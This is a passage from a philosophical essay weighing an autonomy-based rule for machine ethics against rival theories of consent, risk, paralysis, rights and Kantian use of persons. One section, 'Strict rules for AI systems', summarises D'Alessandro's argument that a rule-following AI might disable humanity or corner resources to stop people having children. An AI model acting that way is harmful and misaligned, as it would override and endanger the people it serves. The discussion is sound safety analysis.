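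The autonomy principle doesn't quite match either of Enoch's values. Like sovereignty, it protects the father's plan to salt his dinner as firmly as the believer's plan to refuse blood, but it doesn't forbid a secret experiment on a sleeping patient, who surely has the final say over her own body. It doesn't match Enoch's other value because it gives no weight to how deep a commitment is. Hooker's implied consent, which we attribute to people because rationality requires it, has the same fault as asking what the believer would want if she were perfectly rational.

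Enoch's distinction also helps with Ulysses contracts. He describes a composer who insists that an apparent mistake in her score is deliberate. We might correct it out of respect for her deeper commitments, but we can't claim to be respecting her sovereignty. Similarly, doctors who admit the woman with the restaurant over her competent objection may be faithful to what she cares about most, but they are still overruling her. Enoch also considers a conscious Christian Scientist whose will weakens and who asks for blood after all. He thinks it is clear that doctors should treat her, perhaps because of her sovereignty.

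### A veto for everyone

When an act affects several people, we may not be able to get everyone's consent. Parfit discusses this problem in the first volume of *On What Matters* (2011), starting from Kant's remark that the victim of a false promise can't possibly agree to the way the promiser is treating him. O'Neill's test of consent is one way to develop that remark. Another is that we may never treat people in ways they would refuse if asked, but this gives everyone a veto.

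In one of Parfit's examples, White and Grey are trapped in collapsing wreckage, and a rescuer can save either White's life or Grey's leg. If she needs consent from both, and Grey won't agree to lose his leg and White won't agree to die, she may not help either. She also may not stand by, since both would object to that. The autonomy principle gives a veto only to people with ethical plans, but it leads to the same impasse between the two guests who want the last slice of brie.

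Parfit prefers to ask whether people *could rationally* consent if they knew the facts and had the power to decide. Grey could rationally agree to lose his leg so that White can live, but White couldn't rationally agree to die to save Grey's leg. The rescuer should therefore save White, even if Grey objects. The test also works for the party case. Either Ann or Ben may take the cheese, because each could rationally let the other have it.

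These answers depend on Parfit's view that we often have enough reason to accept a loss when someone else would otherwise suffer a much greater one, even though we may also have enough reason not to. If it were always irrational to accept a loss for a stranger's sake, Grey would again be able to veto the rescue.

Parfit's test can also permit too much. He accepts that a person could rationally agree to die to save five others, so the test doesn't forbid killing that person without asking. The believer could perhaps also rationally agree to the transfusion she refuses. Parfit holds that people also have rights not to be treated in certain ways without their *actual* consent, so he doesn't offer the test as the whole of morality. A right over one's own body would rule out the surgeon's secret experiment, even though it blocked no plan, and wouldn't give Ben a veto over who eats the cheese.

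## Risk, omissions and distant effects

Kim and colleagues apply the autonomy principle to a driver who has half a second to choose between two collisions. She can't ask anyone for consent, and she doesn't know for certain how either choice will end. The principle gives a sensible answer in this case, but its treatment of omissions and risks causes trouble in other cases.

### The braking case

Ben dashes out in front of Ann's fast-moving car while Carl follows close behind her. If Ann slams on the brakes, Carl may crash into her. Write

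- R(b): Ben is running out in front of Ann's car.
- F(c): Carl is close behind her.
- S(a): Ann slams on the brakes.
- W(x): x has a job to go to tomorrow.
- G(x): x goes to work tomorrow.

Ann can adopt either of two plans:

R(b) ∧ F(c) ⇒ S(a)

R(b) ∧ F(c) ⇒ ¬S(a)

Ben and Carl both plan to go to work tomorrow, and to do many other things that a serious injury would prevent. Braking is consistent with Carl's plan if

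◇P(S(a) ∧ G(c)) ∨ ¬□P(R(b) ∧ F(c) ∧ W(c))

The part before the ∨ is true, because Ann can rationally believe that Carl will stop in time. Kim and colleagues say that this is enough even if it is improbable. Not braking is consistent with Ben's plan if

◇P(¬S(a) ∧ G(b)) ∨ ¬□P(R(b) ∧ F(c) ∧ W(b))

Here both parts are false. Ann can't rationally believe that Ben will go to work after her car hits him at full speed, and he can obviously have a job and still run into the road while Carl follows her. So not braking violates Ben's autonomy. Braking is the only plan that violates no one's autonomy, so Ann must brake, and Kim and colleagues see no need to compare welfare.

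Most drivers would brake too, but perhaps not for this reason. Suppose Carl's vehicle is a minibus with ten people in it. Braking has a 90% chance of killing all ten, and Ben will certainly die if Ann doesn't brake. Braking then causes nine deaths on average instead of one, yet the principle still requires it. Now suppose Ben has a one-in-a-hundred chance of leaping clear. Not braking is no longer certain to defeat his plans, so the principle allows both options. The utilitarian principle then decides between them, so this small change in Ben's chances means that Ann must not brake.

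Pedestrians sometimes jump out of the way, so it is doubtful that not braking fails the test even in the original case. Kim and colleagues let Ann hope for the best about Carl but not about Ben. If both collisions were certain, both of her plans would violate someone's autonomy, and the principle wouldn't help her choose.

### How far the duty to rescue reaches

Not braking is an omission, and the formula treats it just like an action. Suppose Ann is walking past a lake where Ben is drowning, and nobody else is near. If she walks on, he will certainly die and won't go to work tomorrow. Her plan to walk on whenever she would rather stay dry therefore violates his autonomy, and she must pull him out.

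Few people would object to that, but the principle sets no limit on the harm she must accept, so she must go in even if she will lose both legs. In "A Defense of Abortion" (1971), Judith Jarvis Thomson imagines that music lovers have kidnapped you and connected your kidneys to a famous violinist, who will die unless he stays connected for nine months. Thomson thinks that staying would be kind, but that you don't owe it to him. Under the autonomy principle you must stay, for nine years if necessary, because disconnecting him would defeat all his plans. You could reply that his plans also defeat yours, but then the reasoning is circular, as it was for the two swimmers and the lifebuoy.

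The duty also disappears if anyone else might help. If a second walker is on the far side of the lake, each can rationally believe that the other will go in, so neither violates Ben's autonomy by walking on. Someone who gives nothing to famine relief can likewise believe that another donor will make up the difference. The utilitarian principle may still require all of them to help. But it is odd that respect for Ben's autonomy requires a lone passer-by to give up her legs but doesn't require either of two passers-by to get wet.

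A natural repair is to distinguish killing Ben from letting him die. If Ann doesn't brake, her own car kills him, whereas the walker had nothing to do with his falling into the lake. People can kill without moving. In *The Paralysis Argument*, MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) discuss a case by the philosopher Jonathan Bennett where an earthquake throws you on top of someone, who will suffocate unless you get up. They think staying put would not count as merely letting her die. With this distinction, a theory can condemn Ann without giving everyone an unlimited duty to rescue.

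The 2018 version of the principle might have allowed a walker to leave a drowning man alone, because the walker doesn't interfere with him in the ordinary sense. Hooker and Kim wrote that violations generally involve coercion, disabling injury, suppressing someone's rational faculties, or death. The 2021 test no longer refers to interference, so it doesn't distinguish between leaving the man alone and interfering with him.

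The difference matters in a case that MacAskill and Mogensen take from the British philosopher Philippa Foot. You are driving to a beach to save five people from the tide, but you can get there in time only by running over someone who is blocking the path. Most people think you must stop. But if all the deaths are certain, the 2021 test forbids both stopping and driving on, because each defeats somebody's plans.

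### Risks that stop short of certainty

Suppose the bully from the party loads five of the six chambers of a revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at a sleeping guest and pulls the trigger. He can rationally believe that the hammer will fall on the empty chamber, so he doesn't violate the guest's autonomy. Under the utilitarian principle, his act would normally be wrong, but not if other people gained enough from it, just as it wasn't wrong for him to block the table when enough guests were amused. MacAskill and Mogensen reject the similar view that a possible effect counts against an act only if the agent could know it will follow. They say any such view would permit reckless endangerment.

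The obvious remedy is to say that *any* chance of thwarting somebody's plan violates the principle. But then nobody could drive. MacAskill and Mogensen cite figures from 2011 according to which an average American motorist has three or four accidents in a lifetime, and three in every thousand accidents involve a death. That makes the chance of being in a fatal accident about

3.5 × 0.003 ≈ 1%

Some of the dead are the drivers themselves, so suppose the chance of killing someone else is 0.7%. If Ann makes two trips a day for fifty years, she makes 36,500 trips, and her risk per trip is about 1 in 5 million. Writing p for that risk and treating the trips as independent, the chance of at least one fatal accident in n trips is

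1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Driving | Trips | Chance of killing someone else |
|---|---|---|
| Ann, one trip | 1 | 1 in 5 million |
| Ann, one year | 730 | about 1 in 6,800 |
| Ann, fifty years | 36,500 | about 1 in 140 |
| 100,000 drivers, one year | 73 million | over 99.9999% |

A ban on any risk at all would forbid the first trip and stop Ann from lending her neighbour a ladder. D'Alessandro (2024) similarly argues in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* that if we prohibit every action with a nonzero chance of causing serious harm, an AI system can't do anything.

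Suppose we allow risks below one in a million instead. The risk from each of Ann's trips is below that limit, but the risk from a year of her driving isn't. The theory seems to require us to look at more than one trip, because a person's plan is the most general one that describes her reasons, and Ann plans to drive whenever she needs to get somewhere. If we looked only at single trips, people could make any danger acceptable by dividing it into small enough risks.

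A single cutoff also doesn't account for how bad the harm would be. MacAskill and Mogensen imagine that you are about to press a button that would bring a modest benefit but has a chance, just below the cutoff, of killing one person. You then learn that the button has the same chance of killing a million people. Clearly you ought to reconsider, but under the cutoff you don't have to. D'Alessandro adds that a cutoff is arbitrary and gives an agent no basis for choosing between two prohibited acts, even if one would cause a thousand deaths and the other human extinction.

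### Nozick's problem and its successors

The American philosopher Robert Nozick believes that people have natural rights. In the fourth chapter of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he asks how small a chance of violating a right can be and still count as a violation. One possible rule is to multiply the harm by its probability and forbid any act whose expected harm is at least as large as that of the least serious certain violation. Nozick points out that this would set the limit close to zero, because on the traditional view of natural rights, stealing even a pin violates them.

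The autonomy principle has the same difficulty, because it protects Ben's plan to eat a slice of brie as firmly as his plan to stay alive. If a trip has a 1 in 5 million chance of killing someone, its expected harm exceeds the loss of the brie whenever a life is worth more than five million slices. Eating that many would take over 47 years at one slice every five minutes, day and night. Hardly anyone would trade a life for that much brie, so even one trip would exceed the principle's limit.

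Nozick also considers letting people take risks as long as they compensate anyone they hurt. This works badly for death, and people would live in fear of some injuries even if they knew they would be compensated. He suggests that society may ban someone from an ordinary activity if they would be especially dangerous doing it, such as a person with epilepsy who wants to drive, but must compensate them for the disadvantage. Nobody owes compensation to a person prevented from playing Russian roulette on others. Ann therefore differs from the bully because driving is part of normal life, and not just because the odds differ. But somebody then has to judge which activities are important enough, and the autonomy principle includes no ranking of them.

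Madeleine Hayenhjelm and Jonathan Wolff surveyed later work in "The Moral Problem of Risk Impositions" (2012). They describe a "problem of paralysis": almost everything we do puts others at some risk, so people can't have a strict right not to be put at risk. Comparing total costs with total benefits avoids paralysis, but it can justify putting a few people in great danger for the convenience of many. Contractualists, who ask what principles each person could reasonably reject, refuse to add up benefits in this way, and Hayenhjelm and Wolff warn that paralysis may then return.

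The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposes that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if the risk is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. This seems right for careful driving, since Ben, whom it puts at risk, is sometimes a passenger and buys food that comes by lorry. The proposal is less convincing for people who live beside a busy road and gain little from traffic. Like Mill's defence of competition, it also justifies a general practice rather than each person's plan.

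### The bomb in the crowd

An act can be certain to defeat someone's plan even when nobody can tell whose. Suppose a terrorist throws a bomb into a crowd of a hundred people, knowing that it will kill exactly one of them. For each person, he can rationally believe that this person will survive and go to work tomorrow. If we test his plan against each person's plan separately, it passes every time.

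Joint autonomy closes this gap by testing his plan against everyone's together. Write B(a) for his throwing the bomb and G(1), …, G(100) for the people's going to work. In the terms of the 2021 test, his action fails because

□¬P(B(a) ∧ G(1) ∧ G(2) ∧ … ∧ G(100))

The bomber must believe that the others can't all go to work if he throws the bomb. Their reasons and his can also all apply at once, so he violates their joint autonomy even though he can't name a victim.

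Kim and colleagues add that the protected plans must be consistent with each other. Suppose Ann and Ben each plan to eat the last slice of brie. Their plans can't both succeed, whatever the waiter does, so without this condition he would violate their joint autonomy by bringing out the soup.

The joint version still depends on certainty. Suppose a different bomb gives each of a thousand people an independent 1% chance of dying. It will kill ten people on average, but the chance that everyone survives is

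0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004

or about 1 in 23,000. If the terrorist can rationally believe that this will happen, he may throw the bomb that kills ten people on average, though not the one that kills exactly one.

A defender of the principle can reply that nobody can rationally believe something so unlikely. But then the principle also forbids opening a road that 100,000 drivers will use for a year, because the chance that none of them will kill anybody is even smaller. It also forbids releasing the software for a large fleet of self-driving cars, which is a problem for a principle meant to guide the software's designers. Withholding the software may violate the principle too, because the principle counts omissions, and if the software is safer than human drivers, some people will die without it.

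### The paralysis argument

Everyday acts also have effects that reach much further than the next junction. MacAskill and Mogensen argue that these effects make trouble for anyone who thinks that doing harm is worse than allowing it. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. By driving out to buy milk, Ann slightly delays other people. If one of them conceives a child that day, even a tiny delay probably means that a different sperm fertilizes the egg and a different child is born. Not every trip does this, but each has a significant chance of doing so.
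2. Everything that this child does, and everything that her descendants do, is then partly a result of Ann's trip. Over the centuries this will include fatal accidents that would not otherwise have happened, though Ann has no reason to expect that she will cause more deaths than she prevents.
3. Reasons against doing harm are stronger than reasons against allowing it, and stronger than reasons to benefit people.
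4. Reasons to benefit people are no stronger than reasons to let them benefit in other ways. If you can use a vial of medicine to save one person, or leave it for someone else who will save five, you should leave it.
5. When we don't know what will happen, we should weigh each possible outcome by its probability.

It follows that Ann should stay at home and do as little as possible. A little arithmetic explains why the milk can't make up for the remote effects. Let H be the number of remote deaths she should expect and B the number of remote lives saved, and suppose both are the same whether she goes out or stays in. Let doing harm count k times as much as allowing it. Then

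going out: B − kH

staying in: B − H

Staying in is better by (k − 1)H. If H is 1,000 and k is 2, her reason to stay in is as strong as her reason to avoid allowing a thousand deaths.

MacAskill and Mogensen don't recommend paralysis. They think an argument that leads to paralysis counts against the asymmetries it assumes. The only other way they find to avoid it is for people to devote their lives to improving the long-run future, so that benefits of the same size offset the harms.

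One might say instead that Ann doesn't *do* these harms, because they come about through other people's free choices or through very complicated chains of causes. MacAskill and Mogensen answer the first point with an arms dealer, who shouldn't sell to a murderous dictator even if a competitor will. They answer the second with a conjuror's box full of unknown machinery. If you press its button knowing that someone in the front row will then die, you have killed that person, however complicated the machinery is.

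In *The Paralysis of Deontology?* (2021), the philosopher Richard Chappell discusses David O'Brien's suggestion that the constraints should cover only harms that people intend or use as a means. Ann could then buy milk, because she doesn't intend any future accident. But the driver on the way to the beach doesn't intend the death of the person on the path either, and most people who accept constraints want one that forbids him to run the person over. Chappell suspects that our intuitions respond to how vividly we picture the victim. If so, a constraint against running the person over is no better justified than one against buying milk.

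*Deontology, the Paralysis Argument and Altruistic Longtermism*, a forum post, argues that the benefits of everyday acts may be large enough to compensate for the harms, even if harms count for more. That may be true, but B drops out of the comparison above, so staying in would still be better. The reply works only if people are free to do less than the best. The post's objection to the proposed escape is more persuasive. Anyone who helps humanity survive longer also helps to cause all the harms that people will do in the extra time.

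The best reply seems to be that of Unruh (2023), who holds in *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences* that doing harm is no worse than allowing it when the act, judged beforehand, doesn't raise anyone's risk of harm. As far as Ann can tell, her trip is as likely to save any given person in the year 2300 as to kill him.

MacAskill and Mogensen object to a similar idea with a case from the philosopher Frances Kamm. A town buys an ambulance that will automatically run over a pedestrian whenever this is necessary to save a greater number of patients on board. Everyone in the town may be safer as a result, yet buying it seems wrong. One difference from Ann's trip is that the ambulance will at some point turn a particular pedestrian's small risk into near-certain death, and the town knows this when it buys it. But Ann's driving still slightly raises the risk to people on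 the road today, so Unruh's reply does nothing to solve Nozick's problem.

### From harms to thwarted plans

The autonomy principle doesn't weigh harms against benefits, so the paralysis argument can't apply to it unchanged. For any particular person in the future, Ann can rationally believe that buying milk won't defeat his plans. If only strict certainty counts, she can believe this about all of them together and so pass the joint test as well, but that same lenient standard allowed the bully to fire the revolver.

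If near-certainty is enough, her trip fails the 2021 test. Staying at home fails too, because other people will then die in accidents that her trip would have prevented, and the test doesn't distinguish causing those deaths from allowing them. The principle would therefore forbid everything she could do. Working for posterity wouldn't help either, since no amount of good can make a plan permissible if it fails the autonomy test.

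It is also unclear whose plans belong in the joint test. The people in the crowd exist whether or not the bomb goes off, but Ann's trip helps determine who will exist. MacAskill and Mogensen respond to a similar worry about harm by pointing to people her trip affects who would have existed anyway. They expect there to be such people for hundreds or thousands of years, so her trip could still thwart many plans.

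### Strict rules for AI systems

D'Alessandro considers whether a powerful AI system that acted on rules like these would be safe, meaning unlikely to harm people unduly, above all by causing something like human extinction. He concludes that following standard deontological theories wouldn't make a system safe. If harms count for much more than benefits, creating a person may be wrong, because every life contains much pain. A system that believed this might expect people to use it to create vast numbers of new people. If it wanted to minimize its own future wrongs, it might disable humanity before they could do so.

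This argument concerns what certain principles imply and gives no evidence about how any actual system behaves. It also requires the system to follow those principles much further than most people would. Many deontologists would say that a rule against killing forbids me to kill now, even to prevent myself from killing more people later. D'Alessandro replies that some philosophers reject this reading, and that even a system that accepted it could try to persuade people to stop having children.

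In a footnote he suggests that the system could buy up much of the world's resources and refuse to sell them at prices families could afford. The autonomy principle would forbid the system to kill or sterilize people who plan to have children. But if they plan to have children only when they can afford them, the system would merely stop them from meeting that condition, like the driver who kept Ben on the kerb.

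D'Alessandro thinks that libertarian theories may avoid some of these dangers. Their rules against using people or interfering with them without their consent are close to the autonomy principle. But he worries that such theories might protect a hobbyist who engineers a deadly virus in his garage. Under the 2021 test, the hobbyist violates nobody's autonomy as long as he can rationally believe that the virus won't get out.

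## Replacing the ban with a weaker or narrower principle

The autonomy principle forbids Ann to take the last slice of brie, yet it allows a hobbyist to risk releasing a deadly virus. Rewording people's plans to fix one of these problems tends to make the other worse, so the mistake may be requiring everyone's plans to be consistent. Four proposals drop that requirement. The first keeps a duty not to interfere but lets other duties outweigh it. The second forbids interfering with what rightfully belongs to a person, the third forbids using people merely as means, and the fourth forbids doing what no principle justifiable to each person would allow.

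### Pro tanto duties

The Scottish philosopher W. D. Ross argued in *The Right and the Good* (1930) that we have several basic duties, none of them absolute. These are pro tanto duties, which Ross called "prima facie". Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, list his seven: keeping promises, making amends for wrongs, returning favours, treating people as they deserve, doing good, avoiding harm and improving oneself. When duties conflict, the right act is the one for which the duties in favour most outweigh the duties against. Ross gave no formula for weighing them and thought that each case took judgement.

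We could weaken the autonomy principle in this way by adding an eighth duty, not to thwart anyone's ethical plan without their consent. Breaking the attacker's leg would still count against the defender, because it would ruin the attacker's Saturday football, but protecting the walker would count for more. If Ann's braking would probably kill ten people in a minibus, their lives could outweigh Ben's.

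The cheese is harder than it looks. Suppose the slice would give either guest one unit of pleasure, and thwarting a plan counts for *w* units. Then Ann's options score as follows:

Ann takes the slice: 1 − w

Ann leaves it for Ben: 1

Ann should leave the slice for Ben however small *w* is, and by the same reasoning he should leave it for her. Smith, who weighs his paired moral principles against people's non-moral reasons, could say that Ann's own wish for the cheese outweighs her duty to leave it. But Ross thought that an outweighed duty still has moral effects. Someone who rightly breaks a promise, for example, should feel some compunction and make it up to the other person. Ann has no reason to make anything up to Ben if she takes the slice.

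The best reply is that Ross never listed a duty not to thwart plans. Ann breaks no promise and treats Ben no worse than he deserves, and missing a piece of cheese hardly counts as harm, so no duty counts against what she does. This is the right verdict about the cheese, but reaching it this way means giving up the eighth duty. The duties about harm, promises and desert then protect people, and whether anyone had a plan matters very little.

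### Scores for telling the supervisor

Anderson and colleagues complained that Ross's appeal to judgement lets people rationalize whatever they feel like doing. They wanted a procedure that a computer could follow, so they built an advisory program called MedEthEx for one kind of dilemma. A competent adult has refused a treatment, and a health worker must either accept the decision or try again to change the patient's mind. For each option, an expert scores three duties (avoiding harm, doing good and respecting autonomy) from −2 to +2. This gives 18 possible cases. The program learned a general rule from ethicists' verdicts on four of them, and the rule covered the rest.

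Hooker and Kim's rule is to challenge a patient's decision if it "isn't fully autonomous" and accepting it would either do any avoidable harm or sacrifice a large benefit. A decision is fully autonomous if the patient understands her situation, no outside pressure or lack of money forces her choice, and pain, medication or irrational fear isn't distorting her judgement.

Hooker and Kim use the same three duties to illustrate the case of the patient who refuses his medicine. The scores are their own:

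| Option | Avoiding harm | Doing good | Respecting autonomy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the supervisor | 0 | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| Don't tell | 0 | −1 | 2 | 1 |

Not telling wins, which is the answer the Andersons wanted. Hooker and Kim object that the scores work only because a single patient stands to gain. In their case of the imprisoned manager, suppose that *n* people each gain one unit and that violating her autonomy counts for *w*. Adding up the scores favours prison whenever

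n > w

Any fixed weight is therefore too small once enough people own shares, which is why Hooker and Kim thought the score would have to reach −10,001 for ten thousand beneficiaries.

This is a good objection to adding up scores, but the Andersons' machine doesn't do that. Anderson and colleagues say that fixed weights can't express how the duties are related, so they have a program learn a rule. In one of their training cases, a patient refuses an antibiotic because of his long-standing religious beliefs, and he will probably die without it. By their definitions, accepting his decision scores −2 for harm and +2 for autonomy, a total of 0. Trying again to persuade him scores +2 for harm and −1 for autonomy, a total of 1, and counting the benefit to him could only widen the gap. Trying again therefore has the higher total, but the ethicists say that the health worker should accept his decision.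 The learned rule gives the same answer as the ethicists, because under it a fully autonomous decision is never challenged, whatever the other scores are.

The scores also already reflect how many people an act affects, and they can't go above 2. Ten thousand small gains therefore can't overwhelm the manager's autonomy, and nobody has to score it at −10,001. But the cap also means that if saving ten people already scores a 2, saving ten million scores no higher. The learned rule avoids Hooker and Kim's objection by not weighing full autonomy against anything, which makes it a ban again. It bans something as mild as another attempt at persuasion, which wouldn't count as interference under the autonomy principle. The training cases also concern one patient at a time, so they offer no guidance about ten thousand shareholders.

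Hooker and Kim separately object that the machine can be no more reliable than the intuitions of the ethicists who train it. They cite a review of research on professional ethicists, though they admit in a footnote that the review concerns whether ethicists live by their own beliefs. Kim and colleagues later cited studies that test ethicists' judgements directly and find them as open to bias as other people's. These findings are a reason to be cautious about any single verdict. But McDonald's case against the autonomy principle also starts from an intuition, that taking the last slice of brie isn't wrong, and few people would give up that intuition to keep the principle.

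In *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* (2015), Joshua Lucas and Gary Comstock argue that a properly programmed machine may eventually have only one duty, to "satisfice expected welfare", which means to bring about enough welfare and not necessarily the most. The machine would then have no duties to weigh against each other. But the manager's only protection would be that her suffering counts towards the total. This problem led the Andersons to add a duty about autonomy.

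### Exceptions for emergencies

Threshold deontology keeps a flat ban in ordinary life and lifts it when the stakes are high enough. The American legal philosopher Michael Moore defends a view of this kind. He thinks we may not torture an innocent person just because it would do more good than harm, but that we may do so to prevent a sufficiently terrible disaster. If *G* is the harm that breaking the rule would avert and *T* is the threshold, breaking it is permissible only when

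G ≥ T

Ten thousand small gains fall far short of the threshold *T*. Ten billion might reach it if we added them up, but a defender can avoid this by counting only grave harms towards the threshold, so that the manager's protection stays the same however many shareholders there are.

Larry Alexander, another American legal philosopher, raises the most awkward objection in "Deontology at the Threshold" (2000). Suppose the threshold *T* is a thousand lives. I may not kill an innocent person to save 999 others, but I may do so to save a thousand. So if 999 people are in danger, I seem to have a reason to endanger one more, because I could then save all thousand by killing one person.

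A defender can reply that endangering someone to reach the threshold is itself wrong. The threshold may also be vague, like the one for baldness, where no single hair makes the difference. These replies deal with the absurd bargain, but they don't explain why even a vague threshold should lie around a thousand lives rather than around ten.

Even with a threshold, the ban would still forbid Ann to take the slice of cheese, because taking it averts no disaster. If we lowered *T* to zero, she could eat the cheese, but the company could also imprison its manager for any net gain. We would need one threshold for cheese and another for prison, and to set them we would have to decide which things people may insist that others leave alone.

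### Rightful means

Davis used Arthur Ripstein's distinction between interfering with a person and changing his circumstances. Ripstein develops it in *Force and Freedom* (2009), a study of Kant's legal and political philosophy. On his reading of Kant, each person has a right to be independent of other people's choices. She alone decides what to use her *means* for, as long as everybody else can do the same with theirs. Her means are her body, abilities and property. The right doesn't guarantee that her plans will succeed. Others wrong her if they use or damage her means without her permission, but not if they use their own means in a way that makes hers less useful.

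In an earlier article, "Beyond the Harm Principle" (2006), Ripstein imagines letting himself into your house while you are out and taking a nap in your bed. He brings his own sheets, damages nothing, and you never find out. None of your plans has failed, so the autonomy principle doesn't forbid the nap. Ripstein explains that he wrongs you by using your house for a purpose you didn't choose. The surgeon who secretly experiments on a sleeping patient likewise wrongs her by using her body for a purpose she didn't choose.

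This view also handles the printing press better. The printer doesn't touch the copying business owner's scribes, pens or workshop, while the arsonist burns them. Whether the owner planned to copy books or to make a living from copying them no longer matters, though it mattered a great deal under the autonomy principle.

The political philosopher Hillel Steiner keeps the idea of consistency but applies it to rights. In *An Essay on Rights* (1994), he argues that a set of rights is possible only if people can perform all the duties that go with them. If D₁ to Dₙ are those duties, the requirement is that

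P(D₁ ∧ D₂ ∧ … ∧ Dₙ)

This resembles the condition on actions in Kim and colleagues' test, that P(A(a) ∧ A′(b)). They look for conflicts among people's actual plans, whereas Steiner rules out conflicts when assigning the rights. He thinks a set of rights is guaranteed to meet the requirement only if each right gives one person control over a particular thing at a particular place and time, as a property title does. Two people then never have a right to the same thing at once.

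Suppose the host has told the guests to help themselves. Neither Ann nor Ben has a right to the last slice while it is on the serving plate, but whoever takes it has a right that the other not snatch it. Both can easily fulfil the duty not to snatch, even though only one of their plans can succeed. Similarly, neither swimmer has a right to the lifebuoy before getting hold of it.

We can't apply either theory until we know who has which rights, and joint possibility doesn't settle that. People could perform all their duties together even if Ann owned everything in the world and Ben owned nothing. England's 700 monopolies could also meet this condition if no two of them covered the same goods. Whether the printer wrongs the owner of the copying business then depends on whether the law gave the owner a monopoly, which is what we wanted the theory to help us decide.

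Steiner answers with further principles about how to assign rights. He thinks that people own their bodies and that each is entitled to an equal share of the value of natural resources. Ripstein answers that each person has a right to her own body simply as a person, without needing to acquire it. Property is different because if I fence off a field, I place a duty on everyone else to keep out. Ripstein follows Kant in denying that one private person may impose such a duty on others by his own choice. Only a public legal system acting for everyone can make such duties binding. For the same reason, that system must support the poor, who would otherwise depend on other people's permission for a place to sleep.

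This is a good reply for cases involving the body. It explains why murder and enslavement are wrong without appealing to any convention or counting the plans they defeat. For competition, it leaves much of the question to lawmakers, who will need reasons such as Mill's to decide whether to grant monopolies. That may be right, since whether one shop may undercut another seems to depend partly on the rules of trade, while the wrongness of murder doesn't depend on any rules.

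However, the theory makes some rescues harder to justify. When Ann drags Ben out of the path of a car he hasn't seen, she takes hold of his body without his permission. We have to presume he would permit this, but Enoch's argument about sovereignty suggests that hypothetical permission is a weak substitute for actual permission. The theory also implies that Ann wrongs nobody by walking past a man drowning in the lake, since she uses only her own body. Kant would say that she fails in a duty of ethics, not a duty of right, so anyone who adopts Ripstein's principle needs another principle to explain the duty to rescue.

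### Using people merely as means

McDonald thinks Kim and colleagues should have paid more attention to a different part of Kant's ethics, the Formula of Humanity, which forbids us to treat any person, including ourselves, merely as a means, and requires us to treat people as ends. A false promise is wrong under this rule even if it produces the most welfare, because the promiser uses the other person to get what he wants.

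Unlike the autonomy principle, this rule can condemn arrangements that everyone has agreed to. McDonald says the man who buys a car that locks him in has treated his own future self as a mere means to maximizing welfare. The same goes for someone who sells himself into slavery. McDonald also likes the positive half of the formula, which he thinks requires us to further other people's ends as far as we can. He complains that Kim and colleagues say only what is forbidden. This complaint seems a little unfair, because their utilitarian principle requires people to choose the best of the permitted options.

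Treating someone merely as a means is hard to define. In *On What Matters*, Parfit says we do this if we use a person and regard him as a mere tool, whose interests don't limit what we are willing to do to him. He imagines a gangster who regards a coffee seller as he would a vending machine. The gangster would rob the seller if it were worth the trouble, but it isn't, so he pays for his coffee. He treats the seller merely as a means, yet he does nothing wrong by buying coffee.

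Parfit also thinks that we can wrongly use someone without treating him *merely* as a means. In his example, you and your child are trapped in collapsing wreckage with a stranger. You can save your child by using the stranger's body as a shield, which will cost him a leg. You could also save yourself at the cost of his other leg, but you choose to die rather than harm him further. You gave up your life to spare his leg, so you don't regard him as a mere tool, but using him as a shield may still have been wrong. Parfit concludes that whether an act is wrong depends on what we do to people, not on whether we regard them as tools.

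The American philosopher Samuel Kerstein offers a way to answer this in *How to Treat Persons* (2013). On his account, I use another person if I do something to or with him in pursuit of my end, and I intend his presence or participation to help me achieve it. One condition that Kerstein considers for using him *merely* as a means is that he has no chance to prevent the use by withholding his agreement. This condition depends on the other person's chance to refuse rather than on the agent's attitude. The gangster therefore doesn't use the coffee seller merely as a means, since the seller can refuse to sell, but you do use the stranger in the wreckage merely as a means, since the stranger can't refuse.

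But the condition seems too broad. Friends who trick Ben into coming to his own surprise party need him to be there, and he can't refuse a trick he doesn't know about. Hardly anyone would say they have treated him merely as a means. We could add that Ben shares their aim, or would agree to the trick if he knew, but a rule about hypothetical agreement is very different from the simple prohibition McDonald recommends.

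Kerstein's definition of using people gives the right answer in the cheese case, since Ann doesn't need Ben to be at the party. For a similar reason, it doesn't support McDonald's verdict on the swerving cars. It also rules out almost no hard paternalism. If Ann holds Ben back from the road because she is worried about him, she isn't using him to get anything for herself. The positive half of the formula doesn't settle whether she wrongs him either, because Ben's ends include both catching the bus and staying alive.

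McDonald is pessimistic about teaching this rule to machines because he doubts that anyone can divide the idea of a person into observed facts and ethical formulas, as Kim and colleagues' approach would require. A perfect image classifier could separate humans from everything else, but that would not be enough to identify persons, and philosophers disagree about what a person is. Frankfurt thinks that persons are beings with desires about which desires to have, while R. Jay Wallace thinks that the ability to respond to reasons sets them apart. Peter Singer holds that some animals are persons and some human beings aren't. Distinguishing between using a person and using him *merely* as a means takes a further moral judgement.

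Sanwoolu (2025), in *Kantian deontology for AI*, proposes a way for a machine to follow Kantian rules without having to identify persons or ends. Some interpreters of Kant hold that his different formulas give the same results. If they are right, a machine can apply the formula of universal law alone, under which a principle is acceptable only if everyone could act on it. Sanwoolu doesn't claim that machines are moral agents. A young child can tell the truth because her parents insist on it, without understanding why lying is wrong, and a machine could follow Kantian rules in a similar way.

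The machine would still have to identify which features of a situation matter. Sanwoolu thinks that *transformers*, the kind of neural network behind current language models, can replace human judgement here because they interpret each word in the light of the others, and so can distinguish "lies" in "Speak no lies" from "lies" in "He lies down". In 2024, Sanwoolu tried this on Google's model Gemini with the case of a man who bakes bread in an inefficient oven. Gemini's first answer described his principle as baking bread even though it wastes energy, and concluded that he was acting unethically. When Sanwoolu asked for other descriptions, Gemini gave three. According to its answer, using whatever appliances he has would probably fail the test, using this oven because he can't afford a better one might pass or fail, and using it just once while working towards something better would probably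 pass.

McDonald wrote in 2022 that imagining a world where everyone acts on the same plan might take very significant advances in AI. Two years later Gemini could at least imitate this passably, which counts against part of his pessimism. But Gemini's verdict changed with the description of the man's reasons, the same problem that arose with the ambulance driver and her siren. Sanwoolu calls the result a simulation of moral judgement and admits that Gemini's argument relied on bad consequences, where a Kantian would look for a contradiction. We also can't tell from one conversation about bread whether a model can recognize when one person is using another.

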